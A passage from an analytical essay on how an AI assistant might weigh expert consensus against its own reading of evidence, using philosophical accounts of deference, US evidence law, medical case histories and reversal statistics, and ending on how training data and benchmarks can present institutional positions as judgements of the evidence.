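Even when the assistant and the specialists disagree, the specialists are right six times out of seven. An assistant that weighed everything correctly would therefore always side with the specialists, and its yes-or-no answers would be the same as under preemption. But it might weigh badly. If it believed its own readings were right 95 per cent of the time, it would side with itself in every disagreement and be right on 60 per cent of questions instead of 90.

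The table also shows that preemption loses information. An assistant that always reports 0.90 is well calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish 0.93 from 0.86, much like a forecaster who gives the yearly average every day. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) similarly objects that preemption gives poor results when a layperson and an authority already agree, or when both lean the same way to some degree. An assistant that works with credences is usually in this situation.

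Some philosophers accept preemption but not Zagzebski's argument for it. Keren argues in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that Zagzebski overlooks important differences between political and epistemic authority. One difference is that a government can give drivers a reason to keep left by passing a law, but a specialist can't make a drug work by believing in it.

The objection critics press hardest concerns outrageous expert judgements, which *Preemptive Authority* examines. If a doctor whose advice has always been sound tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should refuse. But if the doctor's belief has replaced all the patient's own reasons, she seems to have no grounds left for refusing. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* adds that an expert who means to exploit people would benefit if those people set aside their own grounds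 for suspicion.

Defenders of preemption reply that it replaces a person's reasons about the question itself, not her reasons for treating someone as an authority. Without knowing any pharmacology, the patient may notice that other doctors disagree, or that this one has contradicted himself, and stop regarding him as an authority. This reply handles many cases, but not quite this one, because her reason for doubting the doctor is the number of pills, which is part of his advice. If she stops treating him as an authority because of that number, she is relying on her own view of the question, at least in extreme cases.

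### Treating experts as advisers

The main alternative is to treat an expert's opinion as one strong reason among others. The philosopher Thomas Kelly calls his version the Total Evidence View. On this view, what a person should believe depends on all her evidence, including both the first-order evidence and the fact that other people have reached particular conclusions from it. Lackey (2018) defends a similar position about experts in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. She contrasts the expert as an authority with the expert as an adviser, and argues that the authority model makes widespread disagreement among experts an intractable problem. If an authority's opinion replaces a layperson's own reasons, she has no way to choose between two authorities who disagree. If she treats the experts as advisers, she can use her own reasons to weigh their advice and to reject obviously dangerous advice,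 such as to take 4,000 pills.

The most serious difficulty for this view is that amateurs may add evidence that the experts have already counted and that they themselves aren't qualified to weigh. A patient might read about a trial in which the stroke drug failed. Her specialist knows the trial and still recommends the drug. If she treats the trial as a further reason for doubt, she counts it twice, because his opinion already takes it into account. Grundmann argues in *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement* that the Total Evidence View gives the wrong verdict in several hypothetical cases, and he prefers preemption even for disagreements between equals.

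A defender of total evidence can reply that the patient has weighed her evidence incorrectly. She should consider how much the failed trial adds once she knows the specialist's conclusion. If he knew about the trial and judged it competently, it adds nothing, and she should reach the same conclusion as she would under preemption. The two views then differ only when she has relevant evidence that the specialist lacked, which preemption would discard.

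This reply is correct in principle, but it assumes that she can tell what the specialist has taken into account and how reliable her own reading is. *To preempt or not to preempt* argues that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with the authority's. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends an account of authority designed to avoid Lackey's criticisms, and *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines what duties people might still have towards experts if preemption is wrong. For an assistant, developers can measure part of the answer by testing how often its readings of new evidence turn out to be right, which few patients could do for themselves.

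### Experts who know more and experts who reason better

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two reasons for deferring to an expert. She may have more information, or she may be better at working out what a given body of information supports. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, draws the same line with a weather forecaster. He normally defers both to her information and to her judgement, so if she gives a 60 per cent chance of rain, he does too. As a formula, where *A* is any claim about the weather:

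P(*A* given that the expert's credence in *A* is *x*) = *x*

Easwaran and colleagues describe a case that fits this rule exactly. Two people pool all their information and agree on a credence. One of them then collects more evidence, forgetting nothing, while the other collects none. When the first reports a new credence, the second should adopt it.

The formula fails if either kind of deference is unwarranted. A forecaster may have all the data but draw the wrong conclusion because she is drunk, or she may be sober but lack a crucial fact. In Elga's example, a sober forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent because she doesn't know that the man consulting her has been secretly seeding the clouds. He should adopt the credence she would have if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopting her 5 per cent or ignoring her. If *X* is his extra information, the right-hand side of the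 formula changes from her credence in *A* to her credence in *A* given *X*.

Elga thinks that people should rarely defer to anyone completely. If a forecaster he trusted announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she had gone mad. People can also be wrong about who the experts are. The formula can fail for modest experts, who aren't certain that their own judgement deserves deference, because someone who knows that it does has information the experts lack.

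With more than one expert, copying a credence may not be enough. If three people agree on 0.7, and two of them then collect separate evidence and each arrive at 0.8, the third should move to 0.87, because both have found evidence in the claim's favour. The *x* in the formula must be a credence, so the assistant can't use the survey's 90 per cent.

An assistant that has read widely but run no experiments doesn't fit neatly on either side of Hall's distinction. It may have read more published papers about stroke than any single specialist, but it hasn't seen the unpublished trials or treated patients, and it may not know which research groups the specialists distrust. Its reasoning is also uneven. For example, the models that read the breast cancer papers in full missed nearly all the contradictions in them. On most of the evidence about the drug, the assistant has good reason to defer to both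 the specialists' information and their judgement.

The hospital records are the exception, because the assistant has read them and the specialists haven't. Elga's rule for the cloud-seeder applies here, so the assistant should estimate what the specialists would conclude if they read the records too. If they would interpret them as it did, the credence is 0.93. If they would point out that doctors had given the drug mainly to healthier patients, the records may be worthless as evidence, which leaves the credence at 0.90. If the assistant can't tell which is more likely, it should settle on a credence between the two. Models tend to predict what experts would say. This made it hard to find out whether a model had a judgement of its own, but it helps with this task.

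### When an outsider may disagree with experts

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* argues for almost complete deference. Lewis holds that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other person who is equally good at judging the question, and almost no weight beside the consensus of people who are better at it.

Lewis imagines two equally capable people, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After they share all their arguments, Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. An outsider who knows nothing about trees, but knows that the two are equally capable, should settle on 0.6. Lewis thinks Adam should do the same, since an opinion is no more likely to be right for being his own. Moving to 0.6 still takes account of Adam's evidence about the leaves, because his 0.8 already includes it.

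Elga gives a further reason for Adam not to favour himself. If Adam assumed that Beatrice was probably wrong each time they disagreed, then after enough trees he would conclude that he was the better judge, even though no one had checked any of them. An assistant that blamed the specialists for each disagreement could come to the same conclusion about itself in the same way.

Lewis also recommends meeting in the middle when Adam and Beatrice know each other's credences but haven't discussed the tree. This is less convincing. If Adam has seen only the leaves and Beatrice only the bark, multiplying their odds from an even prior gives 0.73, not the midpoint of 0.6. So their symmetry shows that they should reach the same credence, but not that it should be the midpoint.

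Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, also published in 2017, is more optimistic about outsiders. He argues that they can sometimes predict where experts will fail by looking at the incentives in a field. If people would profit from correcting an error, as they would with a mispriced share, an outsider should assume that they have already corrected it. But if nobody gains by fixing an error, it can persist even when many people in the field can see it. In the stroke example, if the drug's patent had expired, no company would have stood to gain from a large new trial, and the specialists could have gone on accepting the drug for years on weak early evidence.

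Lewis replies by asking the outsider, "How are you better?" Finding a bias in the experts isn't enough, because the outsider may share it, and even an unbiased outsider usually knows much less. Biased experts can also do better than chance. A drug company wants favourable results whether or not its drug works, but favourable results are easier to get if it does. Similarly, the patent argument explains why nobody ran the trial, but it doesn't show that the drug would have failed it. The outsider therefore has a reason to be less sure that the drug works, but not yet a reason to think that it doesn't, and should reduce the likelihood ratio for the specialists' agreement, perhaps from 9 to 4, which gives a probability of 0.80 from an even prior.

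Lewis accepts that some fields contain less expertise than they appear to. Public health specialists, for instance, know a great deal about smoking but usually much less about nicotine on its own. He also accepts that some outsiders are right more often than chance would predict. He compares the best of them to venture capitalists, whose bold bets usually fail but include some large successes. Suppose a field's confident claims are wrong 5% of the time, but 20% of the time when a particular critic attacks them. When she attacks a claim, other people should lower their credence in it from 0.95 to 0.8, but they should still think she is probably wrong.

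The harder problem for Lewis is choosing the experts. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have denied that a vastly more powerful bomb was possible, while the Manhattan Project physicists would have said it was. To know which group to believe, an outsider had to understand that the question was about physics, which already takes some grasp of the evidence. Lewis acknowledges that such cases make his rule harder to apply, and suggests checking whether one group changed its mind after talking to the other, or what a third party did after hearing both.

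In *Trusting experts*, Lewis and Oliver Habryka debated how modesty works in practice. Habryka agreed with much of Lewis's philosophy but expected people who applied it naively to do worse than if they thought for themselves. When everyone looks to everyone else, people can stampede, or stand by while each assumes that nothing is wrong. To avoid this, people have to think carefully about how others reached their opinions.

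Modesty may also be self-defeating. By Lewis's account, only a minority of the philosophers who study disagreement hold views like his, so a consistently modest person would apparently have to give up modesty. He responds by not applying the rule to itself, which he admits is inelegant. Another objection is that if everyone deferred, nobody would discover new evidence. Lewis answers that people should investigate and argue from their first-order credences but act on their all-things-considered ones.

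Both sides can agree about what to do with the hospital records. Lewis advises people who think they have evidence the experts lack to make it public and see whether the experts change their minds. Until then, they should use a cautious forecast of how the experts would react, which is close to Elga's rule. If the specialists read the records and keep their view, Lewis would have the assistant give the records less weight. Yudkowsky's argument implies that it should first look at what the specialists stood to lose by changing their minds.

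### How American courts changed their rule

American courts face a version of this choice whenever one side offers scientific testimony. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington refused to admit the results of an early lie detector that relied on blood pressure. It held that a scientific method must have gained general acceptance in its field before a jury could hear about it. Judges who applied this test had to determine whether the relevant specialists thought a method worked, and didn't need to evaluate the method themselves.

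The Supreme Court replaced that test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and an unpublished reanalysis of the human data. The lower courts excluded their testimony because the field did not generally accept such methods.

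The Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Rules of Evidence had displaced the *Frye* test, and that judges must assess for themselves whether expert testimony is reliable. They can consider whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, the method's error rate, and how widely the field accepts it. General acceptance became one factor among several, much as it is on the Total Evidence View. The families still lost when the appeals court applied the new standard in 1995 and excluded their experts again.

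Under *Frye*, a sound new method stays out of court until specialists accept it, a delay that critics of modesty also complain about. *Daubert* lets a judge admit it sooner, but the judge may be wrong about the science. Chief Justice William Rehnquist warned at the time that judges would have to become amateur scientists, and legal scholars have since argued that nobody can have the competence in every science that the rule seems to demand. Several states, including New York and Illinois, still use versions of *Frye*.

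The comparison with an assistant is imperfect, because the judge decides only whether a jury may hear the testimony, not whether it is true. But courts must also justify their reliance on experts in public, as an assistant may have to. Ward (2016), writing about English law in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, argues that only a weak form of deference is appropriate in such settings, and questions Zagzebski's stronger form.

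A list of factors doesn't determine how much weight each should get. In *Acetaminophen*, a combative lawyer's commentary on litigation over the painkiller's use in pregnancy, Schachtman (2026) criticises an appeals court for citing *Daubert* but ignoring one of its factors, general acceptance. The judge had acknowledged significant debate among the relevant scientists, which Schachtman takes as proof that they had not accepted the causal claim.

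In the same litigation, a lawyer argued that the court should admit an expert's opinion because it had persuaded every Senate-confirmed federal scientist. Schachtman replies that one of those officials, Marty Makary, had told physicians only of an association and explicitly disclaimed causation. Even without that discrepancy, the lawyer was substituting a few officials' endorsement for general acceptance among scientists. A judge would need to know whether those officials had assessed the studies themselves or relied on the expert whose testimony was in dispute.

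## When consensus and evidence have diverged, and how often

How far an assistant should defer to experts depends on how often they are wrong, and on whether an outsider could have noticed at the time. In the four medical cases below, the accepted view was wrong about peanuts and ulcers, institutions still disagree about gender dysphoria, and those who rejected the consensus on HIV were badly mistaken. The credences given for an assistant are illustrative and assume it had read only what was in print at the time.

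### Peanuts in infancy

The UK Department of Health, worried by a rise in peanut allergy, advised in 1998 that babies with a family history of allergy should avoid peanuts until age three. The American Academy of Pediatrics soon gave similar advice. This was plausible because a child who never eats peanuts might never become sensitive to them, but nobody had tested the idea in a trial. According to *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy*, the advice lapsed in 2009 for lack of evidence that mothers could prevent food allergies by avoiding peanuts.

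By then there was some reason to suspect that avoiding peanuts did harm. British researchers had noticed that peanut allergy was more common among Jewish children in the UK than in Israel, a difference that *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* puts at tenfold. The two groups had similar ancestry, but *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity* explains that Israeli parents often gave their babies Bamba, a peanut-flavoured corn snack. British parents mostly avoided peanuts. Britain and Israel differ in many other ways, so the comparison was only suggestive.

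The LEAP trial (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy), published in 2015, tested the idea directly. Researchers recruited 640 babies aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. They randomly assigned them either to eat about 6 grams of peanut protein a week or to avoid peanuts until the age of five. *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* reports that 17.2 per cent of the children who avoided peanuts became allergic, compared with 3.2 per cent of those who ate them, so eating peanuts prevented about one allergy for every seven children.

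The benefit also appeared in babies whose skin already reacted slightly to peanut, with rates of 35.3 and 10.6 per cent, according to *Prevention of Food Allergy*. The trial left out 76 babies with stronger skin reactions because they were probably allergic already. It therefore provided no evidence about them, and no direct evidence about babies at ordinary risk.

Suppose a British parent had asked an assistant in early 2009 whether avoiding peanuts lowers a baby's risk of allergy. If the assistant reported only the consensus, it would have repeated the official advice, although this was an institutional position and nobody had established how many allergy specialists believed it. If it reported only its own credence, it might have said 0.25, based on the Israeli comparison. A blended figure of about 0.5 would have suggested that the evidence was evenly balanced. Stating both separately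 would have told the parent that officials advised avoidance, that no trial supported this advice, and that the best available comparison was evidence against it. A year later there was no official advice to report, although the evidence against avoidance was the same.

### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

In the early 1980s most doctors thought that excess acid caused stomach and duodenal ulcers, with stress as a common trigger. Drugs that reduced acid healed the ulcers, but the ulcers usually came back. In 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two doctors in Perth, Australia, reported finding a curved bacterium, later named *Helicobacter pylori*, in the stomachs of 58 of the 100 patients they examined. Nearly all the patients with ulcers had it.

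There were good reasons to doubt that the bacterium caused ulcers. Many people without ulcers carried it too, and it might have settled in tissue that was already damaged. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach. This showed that the infection could cause inflammation, but he was only one person and he didn't get an ulcer.

Stronger evidence came in 1988, when Marshall and his colleagues followed 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers after treatment. Within a year, ulcers returned in 84 per cent of healed patients who were still infected but only 21 per cent of those who were not. The team assigned treatments at random, but this comparison grouped patients by whether their infection had cleared, so the two groups could have differed in other ways. Randomised trials over the next few years supported the same conclusion. A panel convened by the US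 National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients in 1994, and Marshall and Warren won a Nobel prize in 2005.

The experts' doubt was reasonable early in the decade. In 1984 an assistant might have put the probability that bacteria cause most ulcers at 0.2, because most bold proposals in medicine fail. By 1990 it might have said 0.9. If a patient had asked then, an assistant that reported only the consensus would have told her that acid was to blame. One that blended the consensus with its own estimate might have said 0.5, which would not have helped her choose a treatment. An assistant that gave the two separately would have told her that most doctors still blamed acid but that clearing an infection seemed to stop ulcers from coming back. She could then have asked her doctor about antibiotics four years before the panel recommended them.

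### Gender dysphoria in minors

Gender dysphoria is distress caused by a mismatch between a person's sex and their gender identity. Doctors have treated it in minors with puberty blockers, testosterone or oestrogen, and less often with surgery. Institutions that have considered many of the same studies now give conflicting advice. The medical societies call these treatments "gender-affirming care", while the term in a US government rule is "sex-rejecting procedures".

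In England, the paediatrician Hilary Cass published an independent review of the health service's gender care for young people in April 2024. She had commissioned systematic reviews from the University of York. One covered 50 studies of puberty blockers and concluded, as The Press and Journal reported, that "no conclusions can be drawn" about their effect on dysphoria or mental health. The York team did find suggestive evidence of better short-term psychological health with hormones. Cass told The BMJ that there was no evidence that blockers give young people "time to think", according to BMJ Group's *Evidence for puberty blockers and hormone treatment for gender transition wholly inadequate*.

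The UK banned puberty blockers for under-18s outside research later that year. In March 2026 NHS England paused new prescriptions of cross-sex hormones for 16- and 17-year-olds. Its director for specialised services, James Palmer, explained that the evidence did not show whether the hormones help or harm these patients (Sugg, 2026, *NHS England pauses new prescriptions of cross-sex hormones for trans youth*).

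The US Department of Health and Human Services published its own review of gender interventions for minors in 2025. Angelus News' *New England Journal of Medicine publishes article against gender interventions for minors* reports that the review lists harms including infertility and lower bone density. Kathleen McDeavitt, a psychiatrist who took part in the review, points out in the same article that nobody has run a randomised trial of these treatments in minors, and that the existing studies are small, short and inconsistent. Fox News' *Schools, parents clash over gender identity, vaccines and more* includes a separate argument from the reviewers that, even with good evidence of benefit, clinicians could not tell which minors' distress will last and which will recover without medical treatment.

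The American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *Position Statement on Gender Surgery for Children and Adolescents* (2026) recommends delaying surgery until a patient is at least 19. The society acknowledges that much of plastic surgery rests on weak evidence, but argues that this case calls for more caution because the surgery is irreversible, the patients are still developing, and it is uncertain whether they benefit at all.

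CBS News' *Trump administration bars use of Medicaid funds for some youth transgender care* reports that most major American medical organisations, including the American Medical Association (AMA), support access to these treatments. The Endocrine Society's *Society Submits Comments to CMS on Proposed Rule* (2026) argues that qualified professionals, patients and their families should make decisions together, based on scientific evidence and each patient's needs and values. Supporters also contend that withholding treatment isn't neutral, because puberty makes permanent changes too. Some, including Walker (2026) in *HHS Demands Answers From Medical Orgs Over Support for Youth Gender-Affirming Care*, describe the treatment as life-saving. The plastic surgeons reply that suicide is rare in this group and that nobody knows whether surgery prevents it.

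Critics of the Cass Review dispute its methods as well as its conclusions. *Critically appraising the cass report* (Noone, Southgate and colleagues, 2025) argues that the review applied a double standard, because the research it commissioned from patients and clinicians fell short of the standards its systematic reviews applied to other studies. A clinician quoted in The Irish Times' *Thousands of children unsure of gender identity ‘let down by NHS’* (2024) cited a German review that had found puberty blockers safe and effective.

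The American Medical Association (AMA) shows how hard it can be to state an institution's position. WTTW News' *Plastic Surgeons Group Calls for Delaying Gender-Affirming Surgery Until Age 19* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the AMA called the evidence on surgery in minors "insufficient for us to make a definitive statement" and agreed that surgeons should generally wait until adulthood. City Journal's *The American Medical Association Digs in Its Heels on Pediatric Gender Transition*, a critical account, reports that after members objected, the AMA accused the *New York Times* of misrepresenting it. At its annual meeting, the AMA then adopted a policy that supports access to gender-affirming care, counts surgery as part of that care and sets no minimum age. According to the same account, supporters at the meeting had argued that gaps in the evidence are a reason for more research and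 do not justify restricting treatment.

The two sides differ partly over which studies to count. According to Ruth Pearce's *Open letter to NHS Director for Specialised Services*, NHS England's later reviews of hormones found 11 eligible studies, while the York team had found 53 and rated 34 of them moderate or high in quality. The later reviews found fewer partly because they excluded studies whose participants had taken puberty blockers before hormones, which had been the usual sequence of treatment for years. Excluding them makes it easier to attribute an effect to hormones alone, but it leaves out most of what doctors have observed.

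They differ even more over what to do when the evidence is weak. Someone who accepts every finding of the York reviews could still favor either withholding the treatment from children or letting families and doctors decide, depending on how she weighs the harm of a treatment that a patient later regrets against the harm of a puberty that a patient did not want.

Counting institutions would be misleading on both sides. The plastic surgeons relied heavily on the Cass and American reviews and say they did no independent systematic assessment. Axios' *Plastic surgeons urge against surgeries for trans youths* (2026) notes that other medical experts have criticized both reviews. In the other direction, Manhattan Institute's *HHS Issues New Demands to Major Medical Associations and More* calls the American consensus "artificial" because, it argues, two specialist societies largely prop it up. It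 also reports that in October 2026 the health department wrote to several associations asking how they reconcile their positions with its review. If one of them now changes its statement, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it responded to the evidence or to the government.

New evidence is arriving slowly. In a survey of 376 former patients of a youth clinic, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in November 2026 and summarised in Drudge Retort's *Most Transgender Youth Satisfied with Hormone Therapy*, nearly 97 per cent said that starting hormones had been the right decision. This is direct evidence about regret, but the survey had no untreated comparison group and could have missed people who had lost touch with the clinic.

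A British trial called PATHWAYS should provide a comparison group by giving half of its participants puberty blockers at once and the other half after a year (Sugg, 2026, *NHS puberty blocker study sets minimum ages for trans young people*). The medicines regulator raised concerns in February 2026 and later agreed a protocol with minimum ages and stronger safeguards (MHRA, *Update on the PATHWAYS clinical trial*). The High Court has let the trial go ahead (Clinical Trials Arena, *High court gives go ahead for UK puberty blocker trial to continue*). The trial can show the effects of starting treatment a year earlier, but it will take much longer to learn about effects in adulthood.

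Suppose a user asks whether puberty blockers improve the mental health of adolescents with gender dysphoria. If an assistant reported only the consensus, its answer would depend on whether it looked to American medical societies or to the NHS, and neither position is a measure of what specialists believe about the factual question. If it gave only its own credence, it would have to stay close to its prior, since weak studies have a likelihood ratio near 1, and the user could mistake a figure near 0.5 for the result of strong but conflicting evidence. If it blended consensus and credence, the result would depend on which institutions it included. If it reported them separately, it could list the institutions' positions, say that the evidence is thin, and explain that much of the dispute is about what to do under uncertainty, which no credence can settle.

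### Denial that HIV causes AIDS

In 1987 Peter Duesberg, a respected virologist at Berkeley, argued that HIV is harmless and that drug use and other factors cause AIDS. By 2000 the evidence against him was overwhelming. Death rates had risen steeply among people with haemophilia who had caught HIV from contaminated clotting products, but not among those who were uninfected. Combinations of antiretroviral drugs, which attack the virus, had sharply reduced AIDS deaths in rich countries. Trials had shown that short courses of antiretrovirals reduce transmission from mother to baby.

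South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, nevertheless appointed several of the dissenters, including Duesberg, to an advisory panel in 2000. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed a declaration that HIV causes AIDS. The government still resisted providing antiretroviral drugs until a court ordered it in 2002 to make them available to pregnant women, and it adopted a national treatment plan only in 2003.

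In 2008, Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated the harm caused by the delay by comparing the number of people who received the drugs from 2000 to 2005 with the number the country could reasonably have treated. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* gives their estimates that more than 330,000 people died and about 35,000 babies were born with HIV because of the delay. The total loss was about 3.8 million years of life, including 1.6 million for the babies, or about 46 years each.

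Any such estimate depends on what the government could have achieved. *HAART* (2005) describes the treatment as expensive even for South Africa, so some people went untreated for reasons other than denialism. The researchers tried to allow for this by assuming a feasible expansion rather than treatment for all. The same article puts South Africa's AIDS deaths at 370,000 in 2003 alone, so the estimate attributes only part of the deaths to the delay.

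In 2000, all four policies would have given nearly the same answer if the assistant read the evidence well, because almost all specialists accepted that HIV causes AIDS and the assistant's own credence should have been above 0.99. The answers would have differed if it read the evidence badly. Duesberg wrote at length and had excellent credentials, and an assistant that gave his papers too much weight might have reached 0.7. A consensus-only assistant would not have revealed that error, and a blend that leaned on the experts would have mostly hidden it. Both an assistant that gave only its own credence and one that stated both figures would have told a health minister that there was a 30 per cent chance the dissenters were right.

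Even that should not have changed the policy. The trials in mothers and babies were direct evidence that the drugs worked, whatever anyone believed about the theory. A minister who thought the dissenters had a 30 per cent chance of being right would still have saved many lives by providing the drugs.

### What famous cases leave out

These cases show how consensus and evidence can diverge, but not how often. People remember Marshall because he was right. Hundreds of other researchers have proposed unexpected causes for common diseases and been wrong, and hardly anyone tells their stories. A collection of famous scientific disputes therefore makes dissent look more successful than it is.

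Hindsight also makes the evidence look clearer than it was. A historian of ulcer research knows which of the thousands of gastroenterology papers published in 1984 to pick out, but an assistant reading them that year would have had to find it without knowing what later research would show. Hindsight may also distort the credences of 0.25 for peanuts and 0.9 for ulcers, because anyone who chooses them today already knows the answers.

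The dispute over gender dysphoria is less open to this problem because no one knows yet how it will end, but that also means we can't use it to judge which reporting policy does best.

### How often tests overturn accepted practices

Studies of medical reversal offer a less selective count. A reversal occurs when a trial shows that a practice already in use is no better than doing less or than the practice it replaced. In 2013 Vinay Prasad and colleagues published a review of ten years of *New England Journal of Medicine* articles. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* reports that 27 per cent of the articles re-tested an established practice, and 40 per cent of those found evidence for a reversal.

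*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) then examined 3,017 randomised trials from three leading journals and identified 396 reversals, or 13 per cent. But 1,373 of the trials tested new treatments, which could not be reversed because they were not yet in use. Among the other 1,644, the rate was 24 per cent. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* applied a similar method to cancer journals.

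| Sample | Reversals as a share of everything reviewed | Reversals as a share of tests of established practices |
|---|---|---|
| One general journal, 2001–2010 | 11% of articles | 40% |
| Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 13% of trials | 24% |
| Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 4% of trials | 13% |

The practices that researchers test are not a random sample of what doctors believe, so these results don't show that between 13 and 40 per cent of those beliefs are false. A randomised trial is expensive, and it is ethical only if there is real doubt about which treatment is better, so nobody runs one to check whether insulin helps people with type 1 diabetes. Editors at leading journals may also prefer surprising results.

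Many of the reversed practices may never have had a consensus behind them. Herrera-Perez and colleagues called a practice established if it appeared in guidelines or if they could show that doctors used it outside trials, even if it wasn't widespread. Some of the reversals are also uncertain. Systematic reviews confirmed 53 per cent of the 396 and were inconclusive about 28 per cent. The rest had no systematic review.

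One trial on the list offered yearly mammograms to women from about the age of 40. Those women had 17 per cent fewer deaths from breast cancer than the control group. The margin of error ran from 34 per cent fewer deaths to 4 per cent more, so the result was compatible with either no benefit or a large one.

Selection can also hide errors. A company that profits from a treatment has little reason to pay for a trial that might discredit it. Industry alone funded only 9 per cent of the reversals, although it funded 35 to 49 per cent of trials registered from 2006 to 2014. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) distinguishes practices that trials have contradicted from those that remain unproven, and a count of reversals can include only the contradicted ones.

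Suppose doctors accept 1,000 practices, and researchers test the 100 most doubtful and find that 40 don't work. If 1 per cent of the other 900 don't work either, then 49 of the 1,000 don't work, or about 5 per cent. If 20 per cent of the other 900 don't work, the total is 220, or 22 per cent. Researchers would find the same 40 per cent reversal rate in either case. These figures all concern whether treatments work, which is often a harder question than whether a virus causes a disease, so they are little help in estimating the error rate for claims like "HIV causes AIDS".

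### The arithmetic of dissent

An invented example shows why the error rate matters so much. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 consensus claims are wrong. An assistant reads the evidence on each claim and flags those it thinks are mistaken. It flags 60 per cent of the wrong claims and 5 per cent of the right ones, which would be an impressive performance:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
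| Consensus wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Consensus right | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 77.5 | 922.5 | 1,000 |

The assistant flags about 78 claims. The consensus is wrong on 39 per cent of them, nearly eight times the rate across all claims, so the assistant's disagreement is informative. But the consensus is still right on the other 61 per cent.

If the assistant sided with the experts every time, it would be wrong about 50 claims. If it rejected every claim it flagged, it would miss 20 errors and reject 47.5 true claims, for a total of 67.5 mistakes. It does best by lowering its credence without switching sides. The assistant is 12 times as likely to flag a false claim as a true one (0.60 versus 0.05), so a flag lowers its all-things-considered credence in the claim from 0.95 to 0.61. When it raises no flag, its credence rises to 0.98.

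The result changes quickly with the share of consensus claims that are wrong, even if the assistant's skill stays the same:

| Share of consensus claims that are wrong | Flags per 1,000 claims | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56 | 11% |
| 5% | 78 | 39% |
| 13% | 122 | 64% |
| 24% | 182 | 79% |
| 40% | 270 | 89% |

When the assistant and the consensus disagree, the assistant is more often right only if the consensus's error rate on that kind of claim is above about 8 per cent. An assistant with this level of skill should therefore side with the experts on well-tested claims in a mature science, even after finding what looks like a flaw. Its doubts about a common but untested medical practice could deserve more weight than the practice's popularity. But nobody knows the error rate for untested practices, so the assistant would often be unsure whether it was above 8 per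 cent.

People also tend to ask about claims they have heard someone dispute, rather than a random sample. The error rate among these claims will be higher than average if informed critics raise most of the disputes, but it may be no higher if most come from people like the AIDS dissenters.

The assistant's own rates of 60 and 5 per cent are just as uncertain, and hindsight makes them hard to measure. A current model will correctly reject the acid theory of ulcers because its training data includes the outcome of the dispute. To measure its skill fairly, a developer would have to test it on claims that researchers settled only after its training data ended, or train a model only on older text and test it on the controversies of that time. The test would also have to include many claims that held up, to measure how often the model raises a false alarm.

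## How an institution's position comes to be stated as a judgement of the evidence

An assistant looking for expert opinion rarely has a survey to consult. It usually has the website of a health agency or professional society, which states that institution's position. The assistant can honestly report that position as the institution's. Laundering means presenting an institution's or owner's position as if it were the assistant's own weighing of the evidence. It can happen without anyone lying, because each step towards it is small and usually sensible.

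### How the source drops out

Suppose a developer needs thousands of medical questions with known answers. She can't review the trials behind each one, so she takes the answers from professional guidelines, including the stroke society's ten-year-old recommendation. The wording might then change as follows:

| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| The society's guideline | The society recommends the drug for people at risk of a stroke. |
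| A question based on the guideline | Does the drug prevent strokes? Correct answer: yes. |
| The trained assistant's answer | The evidence shows that the drug prevents strokes. |
| Its answer when the patient asks how sure it is | About 95 per cent. |

At the second stage, the recommendation is no longer attributed to the society and becomes a plain factual claim, even though it also depends on side effects and cost. Training then rewards the assistant for answering "yes", whatever the trials found. If the developer checks the assistant's calibration against the same answers, the 95 per cent may look well calibrated, but the check only measures how often the assistant matches the guidelines. The patient doesn't know this and assumes the answer comes from the assistant's reading of the trials.

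An assistant can state an institution's position as a judgement of the evidence without being trained to. If it searches the web under a rule such as "prefer official sources", it may find a professional society's guideline and restate it without naming the society. Its answer can then change overnight if the society edits its page.

### Official guidance as the answer key

In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) built a test called PubHealthBench from 687 UK government guidance documents. They work for the UK Health Security Agency, which issues much of that guidance. A language model wrote most of the test by turning passages of guidance into 8,090 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer and six wrong ones. GPT-4.5 got 92.5 per cent right. Five people with a search engine and about two minutes per question got 88 per cent.

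Every prompt in this test tells the model that the question is about UKHSA guidance, so the test itself doesn't present the guidance as a judgement of the evidence. The instructions for human participants warn that several options may be valid, and ask for the one that best reflects the guidance. But the reviewers checked the questions against the guidance documents, so they would not have caught a mistake in the documents. If officials had built such a test in 2005, the answer marked correct would have been to keep peanuts away from babies with a family history of allergy. Harris and colleagues also removed questions based on withdrawn guidance. Under that rule, the peanut question would have been gone by 2010, and no model would have lost marks for still giving the old advice.

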